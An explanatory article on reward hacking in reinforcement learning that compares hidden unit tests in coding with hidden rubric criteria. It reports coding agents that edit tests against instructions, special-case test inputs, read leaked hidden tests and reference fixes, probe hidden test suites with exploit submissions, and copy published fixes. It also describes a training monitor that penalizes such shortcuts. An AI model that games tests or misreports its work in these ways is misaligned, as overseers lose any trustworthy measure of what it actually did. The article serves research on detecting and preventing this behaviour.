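# Do Hidden Criteria Protect Rubric Rewards as Hidden Tests Protect Coding Rewards?

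## How tests and rubrics become rewards, and three ways to hide a criterion

Reinforcement learning is one of the main ways to improve a language model after its initial training on text. The model writes an answer, a scoring procedure gives it a number (the reward), and an optimization step changes the model's parameters to make answers like the high-scoring ones more probable. This works without a perfect answer for the model to copy. For programming tasks, the score usually comes from unit tests, short programs that run the submitted code on chosen inputs and check the outputs. Open-ended questions in medicine, science or writing have no such tests, so developers increasingly score the answers against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. A second language model, the judge, decides which criteria an answer meets.

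A model trained hard against any score may find ways to raise it without doing the task better. A familiar defence in coding is to hide the tests from the model. It is less clear whether hiding a rubric works, because a rubric often lists what any expert would expect in a good answer, and a model may be able to guess that.

### From a score to an update

Researchers call the model in training the policy. Most studies of rubric rewards train it with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each prompt the policy writes a group of answers, 64 of them in that paper, and the reward function scores each one. The algorithm then compares every score with the rest of the group:

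$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$, $G$ is the size of the group, and $A_i$ is the answer's advantage. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) stresses that the advantage depends entirely on how an answer compares with the other answers to the same prompt. The policy learns nothing from the reward if every answer in a group scores 0.9, or if every answer scores 0.1.

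A unit-test reward takes only a few lines of code. A teaching example in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) copies the policy's program and a test file into a temporary folder, runs the tests with a three-second limit, and returns 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise. On hard problems, every program in a group often scores 0, which leaves no training signal. A common remedy is to reward the policy for the fraction of tests passed. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two rewards and found that partial credit gave a denser signal but no reliable gain in final performance. With the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B, the pass-rate reward ended at 44.2% of problems solved on the first attempt, against 46.4% for the binary reward. The paper's explanation is that the pass rate poorly measures how close a program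 is to being correct, because a shortcut fitted to the supplied tests can pass most of them and a nearly correct program with one small bug can fail many. Rubric rewards give partial credit by design, so the same concern applies to them.

### The rubric reward, worked on one prompt

The recipe that most later work follows comes from Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*. Each prompt $x$ has its own rubric of $k$ criteria. The judge checks an answer $y$ against each criterion, and the reward is the share of the total weight that the answer earns:

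$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

The weight of criterion $j$ is $w_j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the judge finds the criterion met and 0 if not. Gunjal and colleagues point out that a single unit test is the special case with one criterion of weight 1. A difficulty-weighted pass rate over many tests has the same form as the rubric formula.

In an invented example, the prompt is "My father is 68 and takes warfarin. He has a headache. What can he buy at the pharmacy?" Warfarin is a drug that slows blood clotting. The rubric has five criteria, and the policy writes four answers, A to D.

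| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends paracetamol | 5 | met | met | met | met |
| Warns against ibuprofen and aspirin, which raise the risk of bleeding | 5 | met | – | met | – |
| Advises urgent care if the headache is sudden, severe or follows a blow to the head | 4 | – | – | met | – |
| Mentions that several days of regular paracetamol can strengthen warfarin's effect | 4 | – | – | – | – |
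| Uses plain language | 2 | met | met | met | – |
| **Reward (share of 20)** | | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| **Advantage** | | +0.46 | −0.70 | +1.39 | −1.16 |

The mean reward is 0.50 and the standard deviation about 0.215, which gives the advantages in the last row. The paracetamol criterion carries a quarter of the weight but has no effect on this update, because all four answers meet it and it raises the mean by as much as it raises each score. The criterion about prolonged use has no effect either, because no answer meets it. The 0.20 difference between C and A comes from the advice about urgent care. The policy receives only the scores, with no indication of which sentence caused the difference, so training makes all of answer C more probable, including its length and layout.

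In the original experiments, a stronger model wrote the rubrics with the help of a reference answer, usually listing 7 to 20 criteria per prompt. Gunjal and colleagues labelled each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall, and gave each label a fixed weight. The policy was a 7-billion-parameter model that wrote 16 answers per prompt, and the judge was GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap model. In their best variant, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall rating. On HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, this variant did up to 31% better, in relative terms, than a policy whose judge simply rated each answer from 1 to 10. Later studies have mostly kept the weighted sum of criterion scores, which shows which criteria earned the points.

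Later rubrics are longer. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RubricHub*, automatically generated rubrics for about 110,000 prompts, with an average of more than 30 criteria per prompt in medicine and writing. Simple rules check some criteria, such as word counts, and a model judges the rest. Some rubrics also give faults negative weights. In the version of the formula in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), an answer that avoids a fault earns the absolute value of that fault's weight.

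### When the score and the quality part

Training optimizes a proxy score, which stands in for something harder to measure, such as whether the answer would help the person who asked. Because training is designed to raise the proxy score, a rise by itself is weak evidence that the answers have improved. Researchers therefore also compute a reference score, which is a more trusted measure of the same answers that isn't used in training.

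Researchers usually don't train on the trusted score because it costs too much. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, used their stronger judge only for periodic checks because it cost 20 times as much per token as the training judge. Mahmoud and colleagues used a panel of three leading models as their reference, and counted a criterion as met only when all three agreed. The panel applied the same rubrics to the same answers, so any gap between its score and the training judge's comes from differences in judging. This design cannot find faults in the rubric itself. A reference that doesn't use the rubric is better for that. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), two judges from different model families rated each answer from 1 to 10, using only the question and a correct answer for comparison. All of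 these references are language models, so they can miss the same errors as the judge they check.

Reward hacking means raising the proxy score in ways that do not serve the score's purpose. Overoptimization is the stage of training when the proxy score rises while quality falls. The two often occur together, but reward hacking can begin well before quality falls, because a policy can learn a few tricks that raise the score while its answers are still improving overall.

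The classic measurement of overoptimization is by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, who let a large reward model stand in for human raters, trained smaller reward models to imitate it, and then optimized policies against the small ones. The large model's score first rose and later fell as optimization went on, a pattern that Yang and colleagues have since seen with rubric rewards. For reinforcement learning the curve fitted the formula

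$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $R$ is the gain in the large model's score, $d$ measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point (the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two), and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the data. A larger $\beta$ brings the peak earlier.

According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), how far training can safely go depends on the amount of data behind the proxy. If people or models compared $M$ pairs of answers to train the reward model, the useful amount of divergence in training grows only with the logarithm of $M$. A rubric has no such dataset behind it, so this rule gives no stopping point for rubric training, and somebody has to watch a separate score to decide when to stop.

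### Unshown, rotated and held-out criteria

"Hidden" can mean three things when people apply it to a criterion, and each could guard against a different failure.

An unshown criterion counts in the reward but does not appear in the policy's prompt. Withholding the text stops the policy from working down the list and writing a sentence for each item. In coding, an agent that cannot open a test has a harder time special-casing it, which means writing code that recognises the test's inputs and returns the expected outputs. But an unshown criterion still shapes the policy through the score. In the warfarin example, the policy becomes more likely to mention urgent care even though its prompt never includes that criterion.

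A rotated criterion counts at some training steps and not at others. At every step, Yang and colleagues drop a random share of each rubric's criteria from the reward, always keeping at least three. They score all the answers in a group with the same reduced rubric so that the scores are comparable. Rotation targets habits that earn points every time. Many rubrics repeat generic items such as "well-organized" from prompt to prompt, and a policy that opens every answer with a neat bulleted summary can collect those points whatever the summary contains. With rotation, it can collect them only when those items are kept in the reward.

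It also does the same to useful content. If one step drops the urgent-care criterion from the warfarin rubric, answers A and C both score 12 out of 16, and C's extra advice adds nothing to its score at that step. Yang and colleagues show that, for rewards before division by the standard deviation, dropping criteria at random adds noise but leaves each criterion's relative influence unchanged when averaged over many steps. The noise is greatest for an answer whose advantage depends on a single heavily weighted criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition for why rotation might help, not as an established mechanism.

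A held-out criterion never counts in the reward and is used only for measurement. Suppose the point about prolonged paracetamol use had been left out of the warfarin reward from the beginning. If answers mentioned it more often as training on the other four criteria continued, that would be some evidence of broader improvement. If the reward kept rising while fewer answers mentioned it, the gains would look narrow. A held-out criterion does not restrain the policy, so it helps only if someone acts on the measurement by stopping training or going back to an earlier version of the model.

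In *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Shan and Shao (2026) treat the rubric for a prompt as one estimate from a distribution of criteria that someone might reasonably have written, and describe reward hacking as overfitting to that estimate. On this view, rotation and holding out both use more than one estimate. Rotation varies the estimate during training, and a held-out rubric checks the answers against another one, while keeping the rubric's text out of the prompt does neither.

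In coding, the term "hidden test" is used on both sides of this distinction. A test that the agent cannot read may count toward the reward, like an unshown criterion, or be used only for evaluation, like a held-out one. Success with one use is not evidence that the other works.

### Rubric training already leaves the criteria unshown

In the standard set-up, the policy sees only the prompt. Gunjal and colleagues define the answer as a sample from the policy given the prompt $x$, and only the judge uses the rubric, when it scores that answer. *MetaRubric* (2026) uses the same notation but adds the earlier turns of the conversation to the prompt.

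Two papers show what the policy receives as input. Mahmoud and colleagues state that during training the policy saw only the user's message, with no system instruction or rubric criteria, while the judge received the rubric separately. They added the rubric to the policy's prompt only for one diagnostic measurement, separate from training. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, also report that their pipeline does not append criteria to the prompt, and the template they show has a single message containing the question from the dataset.

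*Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) makes the separation an explicit principle. The policy and judge "deliberately see different information": the policy gets the question, and the judge also gets the rubric and a passage from the document on which the question is based. Apart from secrecy, the practical reason is that people who use the finished model will not attach a rubric to their questions, so it has to learn to answer well without one.

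More elaborate systems can give the model a little influence over the judging criteria. *RubricEM* (2026) trains research agents that write planning rubrics for their own use, and these plans can inform the search for new criteria. But an answer is not scored against the agent's own plan, and the agent does not see the final benchmarks' criteria.

Hiding criteria from the policy can therefore matter more in coding than in rubric training. A coding agent may work in a folder that contains its tests, so moving them out of reach changes what it can do. In the usual rubric training run, hiding the rubric would change nothing because the policy already doesn't see it. Mahmoud and colleagues left the criteria out of the prompt when they trained their policies and still found reward hacking.

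## What hiding tests achieves in coding

A unit test gives away part of the answer, because it pairs an input with the output that the grader expects. Suppose a coding agent (a model that can open files, edit them and run commands) has to write a function that counts the primes below *n*, and it can open this test file:

```python
assert count_primes(10) == 4
assert count_primes(100) == 25
```

The following program passes both tests without counting anything:

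```python
def count_primes(n):
    if n == 10:
        return 4
    if n == 100:
        return 25
    return 0
```

If the reward comes from these two assertions, the special-cased program gets the same reward as a correct one and takes less work to write. If the grader uses an input the agent has not seen, such as 50, the special-cased program fails because it returns 0 and the correct count is 15. The agent still knows from the task description what kind of thing the hidden test checks, but it does not know which inputs the test uses. There are too many possible inputs to store answers for, so the practical way to pass is to write code that counts primes.

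### Tasks that no honest program can pass

When a program passes an ordinary test, somebody has to read the code to find out whether it solves the problem or merely fits the test. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this by making some tests wrong on purpose. It adapts tasks from two benchmarks, LiveCodeBench (competition-style programming problems) and SWE-bench Verified (500 repair tasks from real open-source projects). The "one-off" version of a task changes the expected output of a single assertion so that, for example, a function whose correct result is 2 has to return 3 to pass. The "conflicting" version adds an assertion that contradicts an existing one.

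A language model wrote these changes. For the repair tasks, the researchers kept a change only if both the known correct fix and an empty fix failed the altered tests. That left 349 repair tasks and 103 competition problems, each in both versions. The researchers told the agents to prioritize the description over the tests, and to stop and report any test that contradicted it. Every pass therefore violates the instructions, so the pass rate measures how often the agents cheat.

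When models could read and edit the tests, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off repair tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% of the conflicting tasks, and OpenAI's o3 passed 49%. Rates were much lower on the competition problems, where GPT-5 passed 2.9% of the one-off versions. The Claude models mostly edited the tests, despite explicit instructions not to. The OpenAI models also wrote special cases for particular inputs and created objects that would test as equal to any expected value.

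Zhong and colleagues then varied the agents' access to the tests on the repair tasks. Read-only access stopped agents from changing the tests, which helped most with models like Opus 4.1, but special-casing and the comparison trick still worked. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to nearly zero. The design almost guarantees that result, since an agent that cannot read the altered assertion has no way to tell that the passing answer is 3. The few programs that passed mostly seemed to be general enough to handle unexpected tests. The experiment is good evidence that the cheating depended on access to the tests, but not that hiding them makes a model more honest, because the models were already trained and only their access changed.

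Newer models still special-case tests that they can read. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) ran three of Anthropic's models on the LiveCodeBench half of ImpossibleBench. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 21.7% of the impossible tasks, Opus 5.5 passed 2.8% and Haiku 5.5 passed 1.7%, every time by fitting the code to the altered assertion. All the passes came on one-off tasks, where Sonnet's rate was 43%. The other tasks contain two contradictory assertions, which a single special case cannot satisfy. According to *Section 4a*, a web digest of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic's model cheated on 37.5% of a different set of impossible coding problems, or 20.0% when instructed not to hack. The rates for the older Opus 4.6 were 45.0% and 37.5%.

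### The cost to honest work

Hiding the tests also lowered the agents' scores on the original, solvable repair tasks, and read-only access restored them. Agents that can run the tests probably do better because they find out that a fix is wrong while they can still correct it. Another of Zhong and colleagues' experiments supports this explanation. Letting agents submit several times, with feedback on the failed tests, raised the average pass rate on solvable tasks from 80% to 83%. It also raised cheating on the conflicting tasks from 33% to 38%, because the information that helps an agent find a bug also helps it fit the test.

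Developers therefore have some reason to try other remedies before hiding the tests. Clear instructions can greatly reduce cheating on simple problems. GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting competition problems fell from 92% under a loose prompt to 1% under the strictest. The strict prompt helped less on the repair tasks, where it lowered GPT-5's rate from 66% to 54%. Letting agents give up and ask for human help cut the rate on those tasks from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, with fairly little harm to honest work, but it did much less for Opus 4.1. Zhong and colleagues recommend either hiding the tests or making them read-only.

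A training set-up can also give the agent visible tests to work with and base the reward on hidden ones. The gap between the two sets of results could then measure overfitting, but *Countdown-Code* (2026) cautions that a program that passes the visible tests and fails the hidden ones may simply have a bug.

### Tests that check what the task never stated

Some of the honest work lost when tests are hidden may be lost because the tests are bad. One SWE-bench Verified task is to fix an issue in which a date-selection widget crashes when a request contains a very large year. The hidden test also requires the widget to return exactly the string "0-0-0", which appears nowhere in the issue description. A developer could reasonably return whatever the user typed, as the widget does with other bad dates, but that fix would fail the test even though it stops the crash. An agent that could read the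 test would pass easily, but it would be hard to say whether it had cheated or just found out what the maintainers wanted.

*Relic* (2026) gives a rule for such cases: "test instances may be hidden, but task requirements should not be." If the specification requires a program to handle all valid JSON files, a JSON file that the agent has never seen is a fair test. If the specification mentions only JSON and CSV, a YAML test is unfair because the agent had no way to know that YAML was required.

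The best-known coding benchmarks often break this rule. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) gave two language models each task's specification and tests, and asked whether every correct fix that a competent developer might write would pass. They flagged a task only when both models found that some reasonable fix would fail. On tasks that human audits or agent results had already sorted into good and bad, this method caught 89% of the bad tasks and wrongly flagged 4% of the good ones. It flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor.

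The 30 best submissions to SWE-bench Verified solved 31% of the flagged tasks on average, compared with 88% of the others. To check whether the flagged tasks were simply harder, Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen the overly strict tests and regraded 2,186 fixes that had failed them. This time, 61% passed. Loosening a test also lets some wrong fixes through. When the researchers had tests loosened for tasks that neither model had flagged, 29% of the failed fixes passed. The difference still suggests that many of the rejected fixes were correct.

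Human audits have also found tests that reject working code. When OpenAI explained why SWE-bench Verified was no longer suitable for measuring frontier models, it reported that at least 59.4% of the 138 often-failed tasks it audited had such tests. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) describes one of these tasks, in which the tests import a helper function by a name that the issue never gives. OpenAI later estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro tasks are broken because of overly strict tests and several other faults.

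Hidden tests can also be too weak, and an agent can benefit from their gaps without reading them. *SWE-Proof* (2026) used an adversarial auditor to write new tests for fixes that had passed every test in SWE-bench Verified. The auditor looked for inputs on which these fixes behaved differently from the reference fix, and it overturned 26.8% of the passing results.

In training, these faults reward wrong code and penalize correct code. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026), which develops Alibaba's Qwen models, describes a filter it built for such faults. A judge model explores each task's repository, runs commands and reads the tests. It then decides whether the instruction is clear enough to act on and whether the tests match the instruction, which the team calls instruction-test alignment. Alignment is harder to judge than clarity. Against human labels, the judge's best F1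 score (which combines precision and recall, with 100 as the maximum) was about 81 for alignment and 95 for clarity. Seeing the reference fix helped the judge with alignment.

Faulty tasks were much more common among those the policy never solved, so some of the apparent difficulty comes from bad tests. Training on the filtered tasks improved results on SWE-bench Pro and on SWE-bench Multilingual, a version with other programming languages, and left results on SWE-bench Verified about the same. Such filtering deals with unstated requirements without showing the agent the tests.

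### Hidden tests that the agent can reach

Hiding a test works only if the agent cannot access it. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a SWE-bench Pro task, a repair to the automation tool Ansible, in which a readable folder contained both the finished fix and the tests that were meant to be hidden. Claude Opus 4.8 found them, ran the tests, and confirmed that its changed files matched the finished ones byte for byte. It submitted the original developers' patch.

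Shao and colleagues count a run as misleading only if the benchmark exposed something relevant to the score, the agent used it, and the result earned credit. Opening a hidden file without using it does not count. They found 14 misleading runs among the 130 SWE-bench Pro runs they audited. Because they had preselected suspicious runs, this share can't be applied to the whole benchmark, and the 14 include shortcuts other than reading the tests. For the Ansible case, they propose running the hidden tests in a separate environment that the agent cannot read.

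Moving the files may not be enough if the agent can submit more than once. The grader has to run the submitted code, and code that runs close to the tests may be able to pass information back to the agent. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about a task's hidden test suite. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software.

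The cheating made GPT-5.6 Sol's ability very hard to measure. METR usually measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long humans take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating attempts as failures, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes.

### Shortcuts that do not depend on the tests

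An agent can also pass a hidden test by looking up the answer. Most repair tasks come from public projects whose developers fixed the bug long ago. On another SWE-bench Pro task, Shao and colleagues saw an agent find the published fix in the project's public repository and submit it. The code was correct and would have passed any fair test, hidden or not, but the score didn't show whether the agent could repair the bug itself.

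Some graders give credit for no work at all. A chapter-summarizing task in the same audit awarded full marks to an empty submission.

The usual response is to harden the environment by removing whatever leaks the answer. The Qwen team had deleted later changes from the repositories' histories and switched off network access wherever a task didn't need it. They then had an automated reviewer look through the policy's runs on the training tasks for behaviour that might amount to hacking. *The Verification Horizon* reports how often each kind occurred and how often those runs passed:

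| Behaviour | Share of runs | Runs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Overfitting to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Searching the repository's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Tampering with the evaluation software | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Looking up an external fix | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieving the solution itself | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| All runs | – | 60.0% |

Overfitting to visible tests was the most common of these behaviours. Runs that showed it passed less often than average, though about half still passed. The lower pass rate is roughly what one would hope for when the reward depends on more than the visible tests. But the figures pool runs from different tasks, and agents may overfit mainly on tasks they would have failed anyway. GRPO compares answers to the same prompt, so the pooled figures cannot show whether training was discouraging overfitting.

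Agents rarely retrieved the solution, but doing so had the highest pass rate of any behaviour. Hardening is also least effective against it, because retrieval depends on what the agent decides to look for. The Qwen team argue that stronger policies keep finding routes that nobody thought to close in advance. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, saw similar persistence in an environment where the answer could not leak. Nearly every model tested still looked for the answer, mostly on the hardest problems.

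The Qwen team therefore added a monitor that tracks how the agent reaches its answer. During training, it checks each run's commands, network requests and file edits against a list of suspicious patterns, such as a search for the original fix, and reduces the reward if it finds a match. Periodically, a model reviews recent runs, starting with runs that passed and runs that set off the monitor, and the team adds any new shortcut that keeps recurring to the list.

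When the monitor was used in training, the average share of runs on three versions of SWE-bench that passed but also set off the monitor fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, while the share that passed cleanly rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The overall pass rate, which is the sum of the two, fell from about 69% to 61%, so anyone who looked only at the hidden test results would have preferred the policy trained without the monitor. That policy's pass rate could stay high even as its clean performance dropped sharply late in training.

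These figures probably make the monitor look better than it is, because the same monitor shaped the training and decided which passes were clean. If a policy had learned a shortcut that was not on the list, the monitor would have counted the policy as honest.

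## Why secrecy protects a test differently from a rubric criterion

Hiding the tests from a coding agent works well against special-casing, and a developer might expect hiding a rubric to work equally well. A short argument says otherwise:

1. Secrecy helps only by denying the policy an exploit that needs the secret.
2. Good rubric criteria follow from the prompt and from what experts customarily expect.
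3. A capable policy can therefore guess them.
4. So keeping them secret denies the policy little.

The argument is roughly right for criteria that an answer can meet by mentioning something, but weaker for criteria that require a correct fact. Economists have also long studied an exception to the argument's first premise.

### The value of secrecy

Let $S_{\text{visible}}(e)$ be the score of an exploit $e$ when the policy can read the tests or criteria, and $S_{\text{hidden}}(e)$ its score when the policy cannot. The value of secrecy against that exploit is the difference:

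$$V(e) = S_{\text{visible}}(e) - S_{\text{hidden}}(e)$$

The numbers below are illustrative and come from no experiment. Each strategy faces ten tests or ten equally weighted criteria.

| Strategy | Score if visible | Score if hidden | Value of secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table of expected outputs | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| One sentence for each criterion the policy knows or guesses | 10 | 5.4 | 4.6 |
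| Hedging answer | 10 | 8.5 | 1.5 |

The lookup table holds outputs for the ten inputs the agent could read and none for ten others. The policy in the second row correctly guesses 54% of the criteria it cannot read. The hedging answer covers every point a rubric might plausibly include, so it misses only unusual criteria.

The effect of secrecy also depends on how honest work scores. A correct program passes all ten hidden tests, so hiding them puts the lookup table far below it. Suppose a good doctor's short answer meets seven of the ten hidden criteria. Hiding the rubric moves the guessing policy's score below the doctor's, but the hedging answer still scores 1.5 points above the doctor's. GRPO reinforces the answers that score highest in their group, so training would still favour hedging.

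A penalty for padding can deter hedging, which secrecy cannot. *MetaRubric* multiplies the rubric reward by $(1+Q)/2$, where $Q$ is the lowest of three ratings between 0 and 1, for relevance, coherence and concision. If the hedging answer had a $Q$ of 0.2 and the doctor's answer a $Q$ of 0.9, their scores would fall from 8.5 to 5.1 and from 7 to 6.65. The penalty works only if the judge recognises padding, which is difficult when every added sentence is true and vaguely relevant.

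Tests and rubrics differ partly because a binary coding reward is all or nothing, while a rubric usually gives credit for each criterion separately. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of rubric training in medicine and three other domains, instead groups related criteria and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets all of them. If a policy has a 0.54 chance of meeting each criterion by guessing, independently of the others, it completes a group of three with probability $0.54^3$, or about 0.16. On groups worth ten points in total, it would average 1.6 points, compared with 5.4 if each criterion were credited separately.

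Grouping does less against hedging. The hedging answer, with a 0.85 probability of meeting each criterion, still completes 61% of the groups. The doctor, at 0.7 per criterion, completes only 34%, so the hedging answer's lead grows. Treating the criteria as independent understates the doctor's score, since the doctor probably gets related points right together, but the example shows why adding up criteria more strictly doesn't replace a penalty on padding.

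### Why a program cannot hedge

A coding task's specification determines the right output even for inputs nobody has seen. An agent that guesses that a hidden prime-counting test uses the input 50 gains very little, because it still has to work out that there are 15 primes up to 50. But a rubric criterion such as "advises urgent care if the headache is sudden" states the content that earns the point, so a policy that guesses the criterion has most of what it needs to meet it.

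A function must also return a single value for each input, so a program cannot hedge by returning both 15 and 16. A prose answer, however, can recommend rest, mention urgent care, list four possible causes and suggest seeing a doctor, and a judge looking for any one of these will find it.

*TestJack* (2026), a method for auditing coding benchmarks, describes the coding side with three sets of behaviour:

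$$\mathcal{B}(T_0) \subseteq \mathcal{B}(P) \subseteq \mathcal{B}(G)$$

Here $\mathcal{B}(T_0)$ is the behaviour the benchmark's tests check, $\mathcal{B}(P)$ the behaviour the task requires, and $\mathcal{B}(G)$ the behaviour of the reference solution. The required behaviour includes what the task description states and what follows from it together with the project's documentation. The reference solution also contains incidental choices that the description leaves open. A fair hidden test checks something in $\mathcal{B}(P)$, which usually holds far more cases than any test suite covers. For a medical question, the nearest equivalent of $\mathcal{B}(P)$ is the list of points a doctor would expect, which may be short enough to fit into one answer.

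In coding, then, an agent can know everything the tests require and still be unable to do it. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) asked three models from different families whether each task specification gave a competent engineer all the public information needed to satisfy the hidden tests, and kept only those that all three agreed did. The benchmark has 4,404 specifications, including 575 that agents had never solved blind. The reviewers and specification writers had seen the hidden tests, so hindsight may have made some requirements look more obvious than they were.

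### Secrecy can also work through uncertainty

According to the first premise, secrecy helps only by blocking an exploit. An old idea is that it also helps by making people prepare more broadly. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, trace this idea to Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that civil service candidates would study every part of a subject if they did not know which part the examiners would choose. They also quote a 2004 article in the *British Medical Journal* that recommended less predictable targets for English hospitals, by analogy with unseen exams.

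Whether this works depends on how hard the material is for the learner. Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, compares an exam to police looking for speeding drivers. In an invented example, a syllabus has ten topics, the exam covers two of them, and knowing an examined topic is worth 10 units to the student, with effort measured in the same units. If the teacher announces the two topics, any student who can learn a topic with less than 10 units of effort learns only those two. If the teacher keeps them secret, each topic has a one-in-five chance of appearing, so learning it is worth 2 units on average. A student who needs 1 unit of effort per topic then learns all ten, while a student who needs 5 learns none. Lazear therefore recommends announcing the exact requirements to students who find learning hard and setting a vaguer standard for more able ones.

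Rubric training has a loose parallel to deciding whether studying is worth the effort, although a policy makes no such decision. A criterion that no answer in a group meets has no effect on the update, so the reward does not help a policy find a hidden criterion that it would almost never meet by itself.

In a model by Ederer and his co-authors, secrecy has a different benefit. It encourages a worker to balance effort between tasks. An employer wants the worker to put effort into two tasks, and only the worker knows which is easier. If the employer announces fixed pay rates, the worker concentrates on the easier task. Suppose instead that a coin toss decides which task pays 3 per unit of effort and which pays 1, and the worker must allocate four units before learning the result. Spending all four on one task earns either 12 or 4, while spending two on each earns 8 either way. A worker who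 dislikes risk therefore has a reason to divide the effort.

The average is 8 in both cases, so a worker who doesn't mind risk still has no reason to split their effort. Ederer and colleagues prove that some transparent scheme beats any opaque one if the worker's dislike of risk or the employer's need for balanced effort is weak enough, or if the worker has no private knowledge of which task is easier. Risk-averse workers also want more pay under an opaque scheme to make up for the uncertainty.

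Policy training looks more like the case of the worker who doesn't mind risk, because the optimizer raises average reward. On this model, uncertainty about which criteria will count does not push the optimizer to spread improvement across them. This agrees with Yang and colleagues' calculation that dropping criteria at random leaves their average relative influence unchanged. The comparison is inexact because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, and parameter updates are not choices about effort. Still, the best economic argument for secrecy depends on risk aversion, which the training algorithm was not designed to have.

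The worker chooses once, without knowing the scoring rule, whereas a policy receives scores over thousands of updates and can learn what the hidden criteria reward. Strategic classification, a branch of computer science, studies people who change their behaviour to get a favourable decision from an automated rule. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) considers people who cannot see a rule, such as a credit score, and try to learn it. It defines the "price of opacity" as the extra prediction error from hiding the rule, and gives a condition under which hiding the rule increases error and transparency is better.

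*Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) assumes that people respond to a weighted average of past rules because they cannot see the current one. Hiding the rule can then multiply the bound on the decision-maker's mistakes by $1/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ weights the past rules. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the factor is ten. The paper does not concern language models, and its result does not transfer directly to them, but a policy that trains on a different hidden rubric for every prompt is in a similar position. It can most easily learn what rubrics reward on average, which favours generic habits.

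### Criteria that nobody could have derived

The second premise is that good criteria follow from the prompt and from expert custom, and some developers deliberately aim for this. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, Liu and Wang (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write rubrics from the instruction alone. The model may keep a criterion only if it follows from the instruction or the type of task, and if substantively different good answers could meet it. They object to the common practice of deriving criteria from sample answers because it can miss requirements that all the samples meet or all fail.

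Policies trained with a small model's rubrics and a judge did better on average than policies trained with larger reward models that compare answers in pairs. If a small model can write a useful rubric from the prompt alone, a policy that reads the same prompt has enough information to predict much of that rubric.

Other rubrics are less predictable. Gunjal and colleagues wrote theirs with the help of a reference answer, which may contain details that can't be worked out from the prompt. Specialist conventions can also be hard to infer. In *ExpertLongBench* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of long professional writing tasks, a rubric for summaries of legal cases took more than ten hours of experts' time to create. Ruan and colleagues judged that language models at the time could not write criteria as good.

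A capable policy can guess any rubric criterion that a competent reader could derive from the prompt, but a criterion that no reader could derive penalizes good answers whose writers had no way of knowing about it. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) calls a criterion misaligned if it grades an objective that the task did not ask for, because a judge who follows it will reward the wrong thing. Adding surprising items could make a rubric harder to guess, but its scores would then measure quality less well.

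Hidden tests have the same problem when they go beyond the specification, as the date-widget test did. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), 35.5% of the audited tasks had tests that required particular implementation details, and 18.8% had tests for functions that the description didn't mention.

*Relic* includes an audit of CooperBench, in which agents add two interacting features to the same software. The auditors excluded 183 of 652 feature pairs because the tests and the public instructions did not match closely enough. Without those pairs, the pass rate of a single GPT-5.5 agent rose from 55.5% to 66.3%.

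A requirement may not stay secret even if nobody could derive it from the task description. OpenAI describes a task from the web framework Django whose hidden tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description does not explicitly require. While working on the task, GPT-5.2 recalled from its training data that Django had introduced the parameter around the task's version of Django, and reasoned that the hidden tests would check the new behaviour.

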